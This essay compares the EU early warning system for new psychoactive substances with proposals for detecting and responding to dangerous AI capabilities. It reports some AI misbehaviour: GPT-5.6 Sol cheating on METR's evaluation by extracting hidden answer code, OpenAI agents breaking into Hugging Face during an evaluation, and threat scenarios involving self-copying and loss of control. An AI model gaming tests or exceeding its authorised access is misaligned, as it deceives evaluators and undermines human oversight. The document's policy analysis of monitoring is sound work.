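# Drug early warning systems as a model for monitoring new AI capabilities

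## How a drug early warning system works

A drug early warning system is a network of laboratories, hospitals, police forces and public agencies that looks for new drugs, gathers evidence of the harm they do and passes it to people who can act on it. The European Union has run one since 1997 to watch for new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that the United Nations drug conventions do not cover but that may cause harms similar to those of drugs they do. Its work feeds a three-step procedure, detect-assess-list, in which officials and scientists find a new drug, assess its risk and, if the risk is high enough, add it to a list of legally controlled drugs.

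Governments face a comparable problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Developers, the companies or groups that train AI models, often learn what a model can do only after training it. A capability is what an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability, given stated tools, prompting and computing resources. The definition includes these conditions because a model that fails at a task with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and a web browser. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Testers examine these models with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do a given kind of task, especially a dangerous one. People who monitor drugs have dealt with their own version of this problem for almost thirty years, and in Europe the law sets out most of the steps in detail.

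### Why drug law needed early warning

Drug laws mostly work by naming substances. EU criminal law, as amended by *Directive (EU) 2017/2103* (2017), defines a "drug" as any substance covered by the UN conventions of 1961 or 1971 or listed in an annex to the law itself. The annex lists specific compounds, such as N-(1-phenethylpiperidin-4-yl)-N-phenylacrylamide (acryloylfentanyl), a chemical relative of the opioid fentanyl. This precision protects defendants, because courts should convict people only for selling what the law already forbade. But a chemist who alters one part of the molecule has made a compound that may not be on any list, and dealers can sell it until somebody notices and lawmakers ban it.

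The gap became a European concern when MDMA (ecstasy) and similar synthetic drugs spread through the dance-music scene in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The scientific and patent literature had already described many of these drugs, according to the 2019 operating guidelines of the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA), which became the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) in July 2024. Their popular name, "designer drugs", was therefore only partly accurate, since it implied that chemists had designed them to get round the law. Governments worried about unknown health risks, and that police and courts in two countries would struggle to cooperate over a substance that only one of them had banned. In 1997 they agreed on the first EU procedure, which had the same three steps as today's.

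New substances soon appeared faster than the EU's three-step process could handle. From the mid-2000s, shops and websites sold them as "legal highs" or "research chemicals", in packets marked "plant food" or "not for human consumption" to get around consumer law as well. In 2014 and 2015, countries reported around 100 new substances a year. The EU kept the three steps but shortened the deadlines under new rules that took effect in November 2018.

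### From the laboratory to the list

The process usually starts when police or customs officers seize a powder or some tablets and a forensic laboratory finds that they match no drug it screens for. Laboratories also examine samples from hospital emergency departments, death investigations, people who use drugs, and online test purchases, according to the EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)*. Identifying a new substance is harder than routine casework because chemists normally compare an unknown sample with a reference standard, a verified sample of the known compound, and there is often no standard to buy for a new substance.

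Every country in the network has a national focal point, its official contact for drug information, and a Europol national unit, its link to the EU police agency. When a country judges that it has found a new psychoactive substance, one of the two reports it, with the analytical data and the circumstances of the find. The EUDA checks the report against the legal definition and the scientific literature. If the substance qualifies, the agency formally notifies the network, which includes 29 national early warning systems (the 27 member states, Norway and Türkiye), Europol, the European Medicines Agency and the European Commission. Laboratories in other countries can then use the analytical data to add the compound to their own screening.

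In 2025 countries reported 50 substances for the first time, about one a week, bringing the number under monitoring to 1,050 (EUDA, 2026). The number of new substances was half what it had been a decade earlier. The EMCDDA attributed the fall, which had happened by 2019, partly to European controls on open sale and possibly to law enforcement in source countries such as China. These figures count only substances that laboratories identified, so they omit any compound that nobody seized or tested.

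After notification, EUDA staff begin to watch a substance for signals, though notification does not mean that the substance is dangerous enough to ban. A signal is a piece of information, such as a cluster of poisonings, that suggests a new hazard, or a change in a known one, before anyone has confirmed the hazard. Depending on the signal, the agency may monitor the substance more closely, warn health services or write an initial report. The report becomes compulsory once the agency, the Commission or a majority of member states thinks that the substance might pose health or social risks at EU level. To write it, the agency asks the European Medicines Agency whether any medicine contains the substance and Europol whether criminal groups make or sell it. The EU agencies for chemicals, disease control and food safety also provide any information they have.

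The Commission uses the initial report to decide whether to request a risk assessment, which requires indications of severe public health risks. The EUDA's Scientific Committee carries out the assessment. It examines the substance's toxicity, potential for dependence, effects on public order, and current and potential spread, and it records any industrial or research use. The committee works from the available evidence, which can be limited for a recent compound, and the Commission may grant extra time for research. The committee does not assess an active ingredient of a medicine that is authorised, awaiting authorisation or in clinical trials, because another regulator is already responsible for it. It also normally does not assess a substance once the World Health Organization's expert committee has published a review and recommendation on it.

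The last step is listing, the legal act that names a substance (or, in AI policy, a model or a capability) and so attaches duties or prohibitions to it. The Commission lists a drug through a delegated act, a measure it may adopt under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments. It must first consider whether the substance's use and potential to spread are significant, and whether the harm to health is life-threatening. The directive defines harm as life-threatening if the substance is likely to kill people, make them gravely ill, leave them with serious physical or mental damage, or help infections such as blood-borne viruses to spread widely. The Commission must also weigh social harm, such as violence or organised crime. Once the substance is in the annex and member states have changed their national law accordingly, the EU's criminal provisions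 on drug trafficking apply to it as they do to heroin.

The European Union's *Regulation 2017/2101* (2017) set the time limits for the steps up to the risk assessment, and the directive of the same year set those for listing. Since July 2024, the limits up to the risk assessment have been part of *Regulation 2023/1322* (2023), unchanged.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a new substance | National focal point and Europol national unit | "Without undue delay"; no number of days |
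| Answers to the agency's questions | National focal points | 2 weeks |
| Initial report | EUDA | 5 weeks from its requests to the other EU agencies; 6 weeks for a group of chemically similar substances |
| Request for a risk assessment | Commission | 2 weeks from the initial report |
| Risk assessment report | EUDA, through its Scientific Committee | 6 weeks from the request; the Commission may extend this |
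| Delegated act | Commission | "Without undue delay"; if it decides within 6 weeks not to list, it must explain why |
| Chance to object | European Parliament and Council | 2 months, with a possible 2 more |
| Change of national law | Member states | 6 months at most |

If nobody asks for an extension, the risk assessment is finished thirteen weeks after the agency sends its requests. If the Commission then takes six weeks to adopt the act, the Parliament and the Council let their two months run out, and the slowest country uses its full six months, the whole process takes a little over a year. Countries may ban the substance under their own law at any point.

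There is no deadline for deciding whether to write an initial report after a substance is first identified, and most substances never get one. Under the rules in force from 2005 to 2018, countries notified 676 substances. The agency and Europol wrote 25 joint reports, the forerunner of the initial report. Scientists carried out 23 risk assessments, and the EU placed 18 of those substances under control. The other five came under UN control instead, because the UN system was assessing them at around the same time. Since every substance that reached a risk assessment was eventually controlled, the selection that mattered took place earlier, when officials decided which signals deserved a report. The EU still uses the last step, control. On 30 January 2026, the EUDA announced EU action to control three harmful new drugs, according to the news list of drugsandalcohol.ie, an Irish research library.

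The agency can now also warn without any listing. The EU's 2023 regulation created a European Drug Alert System, which sends rapid warnings about serious drug-related risks to national authorities, and a threat assessment service, which examines a danger in more depth and sets out possible responses. According to the EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), the first alert, in November 2025, concerned an already controlled drug, high-potency and pesticide-contaminated cannabis from North America. A pilot threat assessment covered very potent synthetic opioids in the Baltic states, according to the EUDA's *New threat assessment system launched to strengthen Europe’s response to drug-related threats* (2025).

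### Four functions

International guidelines describe in detail how early warning works for floods, storms and other environmental disasters. *From environmental disasters to emerging drugs* (Freestone, Siefried and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *International Journal of Drug Policy*, applies that model to drugs. The model has four components: risk knowledge, or an understanding of the hazards and of who is exposed to them; detection, monitoring and forecasting; response capability; and warning communication. The article also argues for involving people who use drugs in collecting, interpreting and responding to the data. In the disaster model, if any one component fails, the whole system fails, according to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development.

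A system that can end in a ban needs a slightly different division, with the law as a function of its own:

- Detection is finding a new hazard, or a change in a known one.
- Assessment is judging how much harm it could do, to whom and how probably.
- Communication is getting that information to people who can use it, among them laboratories, doctors, officials and the people at risk.
- Legal response is the use of law to restrict the hazard or to impose duties on those who handle it. Listing is the main form.

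Most of what Freestone and colleagues call "risk knowledge" belongs under assessment. Their "response capability" is broader than legal response because it includes a hospital's ability to treat an overdose, which doesn't require a parliament to act.

Separating the functions is useful because each can succeed or fail on its own. When highly potent opioids appear on a market, health services can check that they have enough naloxone, an antidote to opioid poisoning. This requires detection, communication and a rough assessment, but no change in the law. But legal control depends on detection, because customs officers can do very little to enforce a ban on a compound that no laboratory can recognise. The all-or-nothing rule from disaster management therefore seems about right for detection but too strict for legal control.

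### Five features that make the design work

The European design depends on an identifiable unit, independent detectors, a duty to share, a common assessor and a legal consequence.

The system tracks drugs by molecule. With the right instruments, a chemist in Lisbon and another in Riga can confirm that they have the same compound, whatever name is on the packet. The compound also stays the same from the first seizure to the last court case, so the data in the notification, the toxicology in the risk assessment and the entry in the annex all concern the same substance. A poisoning in one country and a seizure in another can therefore count as evidence about the same hazard. Identifying the compound does not settle how dangerous a given packet is. Harm also depends on the dose, what else is in the mixture and whether buyers know what they are taking, so the agency keeps collecting reports of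 poisonings long after the chemistry is clear.

The laboratories that detect new drugs earn nothing from their sale, and many serve police forces, customs services, hospitals or death investigators. The producer, who is usually hidden, has no part in the procedure, so nobody has to decide how far to trust the producer's account of the drug. But the system usually detects a substance only after it has reached the market, when people may already have taken it.

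The law requires each member state, rather than producers, to ensure that its focal point and its Europol unit pass on the available information. It sets no fixed deadline for the first report, and each country judges for itself whether a find meets the definition. The low threshold for reporting partly makes up for this. A substance qualifies if it "may pose" risks similar to those of controlled drugs, so a country can report it before anyone has been hurt, and well before there is evidence of the severe harm that listing requires.

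Once the information arrives, the Scientific Committee assesses it for all the governments, using the same headings for every substance. The 2023 regulation bars committee members from having financial or other interests that could affect their impartiality, and members declare their interests every year. Without a common assessor, more than two dozen governments could interpret the same few case reports differently, and the cross-border problem of the early 1990s would return. The committee only assesses the risk, and the Commission decides whether to list the substance.

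When a report finds a severe risk, the Commission either lists the substance, after which member states must bring their laws into line, or gives the Parliament and the Council its reasons for not doing so. Controlling a substance is known to prompt producers to switch to substitutes. For example, after HHC, a semi-synthetic relative of the active ingredient in cannabis, came under international control, other compounds of the same type became widely available in Europe.

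## What "early warning" means in proposals for AI

Writers on AI policy use "early warning" for several arrangements. Some mean government statistics on AI progress, and others mean tests that developers run on their own models. The phrase also covers offices that would collect and pass on reports of dangerous capabilities, and emergency councils or plans. These arrangements differ in what triggers a warning and who has to act on it. Few cover all four functions of detection, assessment, communication and legal response.

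### Watching AI from outside

The broadest version is in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), which proposes that governments measure AI much as they measure inflation, road traffic or, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the health of the population. Officials would test systems on sale for bias and unreliability, count research papers by field, track scores on standard sets of test problems and estimate how much computing power developers use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already done some of this in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that they performed noticeably worse for some demographic groups than for others.

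Early warning is one of six uses that Whittlestone and Clark give for such data, and their main example is computing power. The more computing power a developer uses to train a language model, the greater the model's potential for good or harm, so a government that knew who was using a lot of it would know where to expect the most capable systems. This signal is rather indirect, because it suggests that a company may soon have a powerful model but not what the model will be able to do. For most purposes, Whittlestone and Clark would limit governments to information that an ordinary customer could get, which rules out examining a model before its release. They also worry that a measurement office might produce figures that no policymaker needs, and suggest starting with small projects that meet a clear policy need.

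### Testing inside the developer

Developers can examine a model before outsiders use it, and since 2023 several have published policies on how to respond to the results. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how these policies work. A policy sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of capability at which extra safeguards begin, and specifies the safeguards for each. The developer then runs capability evaluations at intervals. Some are question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, and some are multi-step tasks that the model must complete by itself. Others, called human uplift studies, measure how much further people get with the model than with the tools they already have.

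If the results approach a threshold, the developer tightens its filters, restricts access or holds back the release. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold but could not clearly rule it out. Two months later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that builds a warning stage into its thresholds. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, while a "red line" marks unacceptable risk and can stop development or release.

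No outside body could detect a new capability this early. Whether anyone else hears of it depends largely on what the developer has promised. Zhang and colleagues cite commitments by Anthropic and Google DeepMind to tell governments when a model reaches certain levels. But the developer chooses the tests, judges the results and bears the cost of acting on them, whereas the laboratories that find new drugs have no stake in selling them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish a policy of this kind, but according to Zhang and colleagues, eight have not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regulators should make such policies compulsory.

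### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

The most detailed design, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, dates from June 2024. It would create a US government office to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and send them to people who can prepare for them. A dual-use capability here is one that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also have defensive uses. A clear example is finding software flaws automatically, which helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. The definition also covers helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

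The template is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an established practice in cybersecurity. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, sometimes through a coordinator, and publishes the flaw only after the maker has had time to fix it. Without the delay, attackers would learn of the flaw at the same time as the people who need protection from it.

In the AI version, the people who discover a capability are called finders. Most would work for developers, but others could be hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. They would report to a coordinator, which would assess the kind of risk and its urgency, then pass the report to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies and, for some dangers, firms such as suppliers of synthetic DNA. Each kind of risk would have a standing working group under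 a lead agency, so that one message could reach everyone concerned.

The designers would sort the reports by adapting a scheme that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. The scheme assigns each flaw a decision, such as "track", "attend" or "act", rather than a severity score from one to ten. An AI version would need agreed definitions, since one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. The designers estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to process between 100 and 1,000 reports. Most reports would at first come from five to ten companies.

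Interviews with 66 experts helped the designers to identify four gaps in the arrangements of the time:

- The evaluation gap was that existing tests might miss dangerous capabilities, and that a test built for one company's model could be hard to use on another's. Nor was there agreement on which capabilities were dangerous enough to matter.
- The reporting gap came from reasons to keep quiet. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations, and employees had no whistleblower protection. A researcher might even commit a crime by checking a finding, for example by making a controlled drug to see whether a model's recipe worked.
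- The coordination gap was that no US body had both the task and the resources to collect reports and share them. A 2023 executive order made companies report some test results to the Commerce Department, but its legal basis was open to challenge. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- The defence gap was that nobody clearly owned some of the risks. Existing agencies dealt with biological and cyber threats, but deception by AI systems and loss of human control fitted none of them well.

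The designers' only attempt to close the evaluation gap was to ask for more money for government testing. They assumed that evaluation techniques exist and will improve. This assumption is important because a clearing house can only pass on what finders have found.

The proposal illustrates the process with two scenarios. In the first, a leading company discovers partway through training that its model has become far better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find weak points in several industries so that operators can repair them. A year later, a hostile state develops a similarly capable model and attacks, with very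 little effect.

The story ends well because the defenders had a year's head start. The designers say the process depends on such a head start, which requires that would-be attackers either don't know about the capability or can't access a model that has it. The coordinator would therefore restrict its warnings to those who need them, whereas the EUDA sends the chemical data on a new drug to its whole network. A head start also helps less when there is nothing to patch. In the other scenario, researchers find that a biological design tool can produce workable designs for viruses, and forecasts suggest that many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Better screening of DNA orders and new vaccines may well take longer.

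Events in 2026 resembled the opening of the cyber scenario. That spring, Anthropic slowed the release of its Mythos model because it judged the model's cyber potential hazardous. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) starts from this episode and proposes an "AI threat fusion center". In the United States, a fusion centre is an office where agencies pool their intelligence.

### Getting a warning to someone who can act

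A report can reach a government office and go no further, which *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats as a separate problem from detection. The paper divides the work into three stages: detection, in which officials receive information about a threat; escalation, in which they roughly assess the information, recognise the threat and tell senior officials; and response, in which the government intervenes in time. Escalation can fail simply because a junior official doesn't know whom to tell, or because a senior one doesn't see why a model that speeds up AI research is a matter of national security. EU drug law makes such failures less likely by making initial reports compulsory and setting the Commission a deadline.

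Wasil and colleagues took their approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness. They also borrowed from nuclear safety, where government inspectors are stationed at the plants, and suggested placing similar inspectors inside AI developers. Regular interviews with developers' staff would be a lighter alternative. Under the reporting rules of 2024, a company had to report the results of its safety tests but not a worrying ability that somebody noticed outside a formal test. Interviews could have caught such abilities. For their most serious scenario, in which AI research done by AI systems runs out of control, they proposed that the government halt the work and secure the model within 48 hours.

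In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed making escalation a weekly routine. A federal council of technical leaders from the main US developers and senior intelligence and security officials would review recent incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The council would also review newly discovered capabilities, including those of foreign models and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter them.

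The council would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation for all these signals and what the government should do if it were true. Its classified assessment would give the evidence for and against each scenario and go to one White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly's model was the Joint Cyber Defence Collaborative, through which CISA got competing technology companies to share threat information with officials and with each other. She thought it lacked "cadence and consequence", meaning a fixed schedule and somebody obliged to act.

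Easterly could point to a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke in while undergoing an evaluation. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. A weekly meeting might well have helped to connect these facts. Her historical cases are weaker evidence because they are all warnings that came true, such as the engineers' doubts about the seals on the Challenger space shuttle. Many warnings come to nothing, and a council that looks every week for the most dangerous explanation will raise some false alarms. Developers would also help to assess threats from their own models, which is the kind of interest that disqualifies an expert from the EUDA's Scientific Committee.

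The White House has since put Jay Clayton, a former US attorney, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. His job includes "plans for responding to SI [superintelligence]-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. His role resembles that of Easterly's single accountable official, but planning responses to threats does not by itself provide a way to detect them.

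### Planning for the emergency itself

China is extending its general emergency system to AI. Its Emergency Response Law distinguishes four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for signs of one and giving early warning, containing it and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security incidents among the dangers to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee has since applied the four phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

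Early warning in this system has the narrower meaning of spotting an emergency that is imminent or already unfolding. Zhang and colleagues would do this by regularly evaluating models' capabilities and monitoring for suspicious user requests. Companies that rent out computing power would watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission. Thresholds and safeguards belong to the first phase, and suspending access to a dangerous model belongs to the third. Much of this is still a proposal. Zhang and colleagues say China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

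Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start with what a government must be able to do once a warning arrives. Their method comes from defence and homeland security, where "capability" means something a government can do, such as cutting off a system's computing power. They devised a deliberately varied set of crises, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They then rated how much each government function would help in each crisis, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether anything else could replace it.

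Mengesha and colleagues' pilot covered only 13 of 65 functions, each rated at most twice, and they treat the results as illustrations. All but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. Some crises involving loss of control required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had half of them might be little better off than one that had none. The method can show whether a government would be able to use a warning, but it does not provide one, because Mengesha and colleagues do not say what should trigger a response.

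### Where the designs come from

These proposals draw on software vulnerability disclosure, cyber defence and emergency management, and none of them names a drug early warning system as its template. Where they resemble the European system, it is most likely because their designers faced a similar problem.

| Design | Borrowed from | Functions it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Government measurement of AI | Official statistics on the economy, traffic and health | Detection, mostly indirect; some assessment |
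| Developers' evaluations and thresholds | Developers' own practice; researchers later drew on aviation and nuclear power | Detection and assessment; communication if the developer has promised it |
| Coordinated disclosure | Software vulnerability disclosure | Communication above all; detection through finders; a first assessment |
| Detection, escalation and response | Counter-terrorism, cybersecurity, pandemic preparedness, nuclear safety | Detection and communication; legal response through emergency intervention |
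| Weekly risks council | The Joint Cyber Defence Collaborative | Assessment and communication |
| China's four phases | General emergency management | Detection, assessment and communication; legal response if thresholds become compulsory |
| Planning for crises | Defence and homeland security planning | Preparation for a response, legal or practical |

Legal response is the least developed function. In most of the designs, a warning leads to a briefing, a repair or an emergency order, and there is no equivalent of the EU's annex of controlled drugs. Those who designed coordinated disclosure want Congress to make reporting compulsory, but a report alone would not restrict the model. Compulsory thresholds like those Zhang and colleagues recommend come closest to listing a drug, because reaching a named level of capability would trigger legal duties.

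### Forecasts, investigations and licences

A forecast estimates what may happen, while an early warning starts from something already observed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. They describe capability evaluations as tripwires, which work even if nobody predicts when a capability will appear. The two approaches can overlap, though. Whittlestone and Clark propose tracking computing power so that officials can anticipate models that do not yet exist.

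Investigation differs from early warning because it looks back at an event to find out why it happened. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, blamed a failure of imagination for the neglect of earlier signs. China's system also separates early warning from the review of past emergencies, which it leaves to the final phase. But investigating a small incident can warn of a larger one. In July 2026, the think tank Center for a New American Security called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and urged policymakers to increase the flow of information and expand the government's capacity to evaluate emerging risks (CNAS 2026).

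Licensing requires permission before anyone can make or sell a thing, as with new medicines, while an early warning system lets the activity go ahead and monitors it for trouble. Wasil and colleagues mention a framework that US senators from both parties put forward in 2024, which raised the possibility of licences for AI systems above a certain level of computing power. Some arrangements are hard to classify. In 2026 the White House asked developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, under a framework whose details it did not plan to publish. This looks like the beginning of a licence, but the columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* saw its real use as giving the government advance notice of what was coming. On that reading it is closer to early warning, because officials get a month to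 prepare for a model but no power to refuse it.

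## What is being watched: compounds and capabilities

An early warning system collects reports from people who work separately, so somebody has to be able to tell when two reports concern the same thing. In the European drug system, chemists can usually settle the matter. AI testers have no equally simple method, and a critic could argue that the comparison with drugs breaks down for this reason:

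1. A warning system needs a unit that two observers can recognise as the same.
2. A compound is such a unit, because it has a molecular structure that laboratories can match.
3. A capability has no such identity, since two careful testers can get different results from one model.
4. So officials cannot notify and count capabilities as they do substances.

A common unit matters more for counting than for warning. Without one, the EUDA could not count new substances or connect cases in different countries. But a hospital warned about very strong blue tablets can prepare before any chemist has identified what they contain.

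### The parts of a capability claim

Whether an AI system can do something depends on the model, its tools, the elicitation, the set of tasks and the minimum success rate that counts as a pass. Elicitation is the effort (prompts, tools, further training, computing time) that testers spend to bring out what a model can do. The claim that a model "can break into company networks" specifies only the model and, loosely, the task. A second tester would have to choose the tools, elicitation and pass mark before checking it.

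The choice of task alone can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs in its own research, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its finished models. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found a wider gap in the length of the tasks that models could manage. The tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter when the model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen than when it worked on software or research.

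The pass mark matters as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's general index of capabilities. A company with lower standards might have passed several of the six.

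### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they need. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

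A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

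In June 2026 METR published the results of its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

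| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The model, the tasks and the model's answers are the same in every row. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about an advanced model. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

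METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The time horizon alone could not establish even how the models rank. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks either below it or far above it, depending on which of the three figures is used.

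The cheating also makes it harder to decide what to report. A model that finds a hidden answer has failed the programming task, but it has shown a skill that a cybersecurity agency would want to know about. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester with slightly different instructions might see less cheating.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

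The other example involves no cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, not just on the share of games solved. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

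A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize, which runs the test, used two harnesses to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

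| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. In the table, reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other, so adding a fixed amount for better memory would not convert one set of scores into the other. More effort does not always help, since the model did worse at low effort than at none in the Standard harness.

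ARC Prize considers both results valid, but the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with its maker's own tools. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) pointed out that many reports then compared this figure with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness, overlooking the distinction. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result separately on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

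Labels are enough to resolve the disagreement over Astra, because a second laboratory using the same games, harness and settings should get roughly the same score. They are not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, because everyone can agree on what happened and still disagree about what counts as success. The critic's third premise is therefore right about a capability described in a few words. It is too strong for a capability tested under stated conditions, unless the model becomes too capable for the test to measure or finds a way around it.

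A shared test does for AI roughly what a reference standard does for a forensic chemist, but it becomes outdated sooner. Chemists will still be able to use a verified sample of acryloylfentanyl to identify the drug in twenty years. By May 2026, little more than a year after introducing the time horizon, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models take longer to outgrow tasks of this kind, but what counts as a pass becomes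 a matter of opinion. METR also keeps some of its tasks private, whereas the EUDA shares its chemical data.

### How exact is a drug?

The critic's premise that chemistry can give a definite answer about compounds is better founded, but it also needs qualifying, because lawmakers may not act on that answer. In 2011 a student in Oklahoma ordered what he thought was a hallucinogen called 2C-E from a supplier in China and sold it to friends for a party. All eight people who took it were hospitalized, and two died. Laboratory tests showed that the substance was Bromo-DragonFLY, an extremely potent hallucinogen with a narrow margin between an active dose and an overdose. Legislators in New York and Pennsylvania responded to the news with bills to ban 2C-E, and nobody added Bromo-DragonFLY to them, as Stackhouse recounts in *Regulators in Wackyland* (2012).

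Identifying the molecule also doesn't establish how strong a packet is or what else is in it. The EU's earlier definition of a new psychoactive substance covered a drug "in pure form or in preparation", so a new compound was still covered when mixed with something else. But people take the whole mixture, and the first European drug alert was about the strength and contamination of cannabis, not a new compound.

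US law can treat different molecules as legally equivalent. In the 1980s a bad batch of MPPP, a chemical relative of the painkiller meperidine, left several healthy people with irreversible symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease. When the authorities banned relatives of meperidine, new ones replaced them. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. On the usual reading, a substance must pass two tests to count as an analogue. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest legal categories. Its effect on the central nervous system must also be substantially similar or greater, or the seller must claim or intend that it is. The law then treats the analogue like a banned drug if somebody intends it for human consumption.

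Chemists can describe exactly how two molecules differ, but chemistry has no fixed threshold for a substantial difference, so a court has to decide. Stackhouse considers laws that rely on this judgment vague and too broad. US appeals courts have rejected complaints of vagueness partly because prosecutors must prove intent, but he argues that sellers easily exploit this requirement. For example, a seller might mark a packet "not for human consumption".

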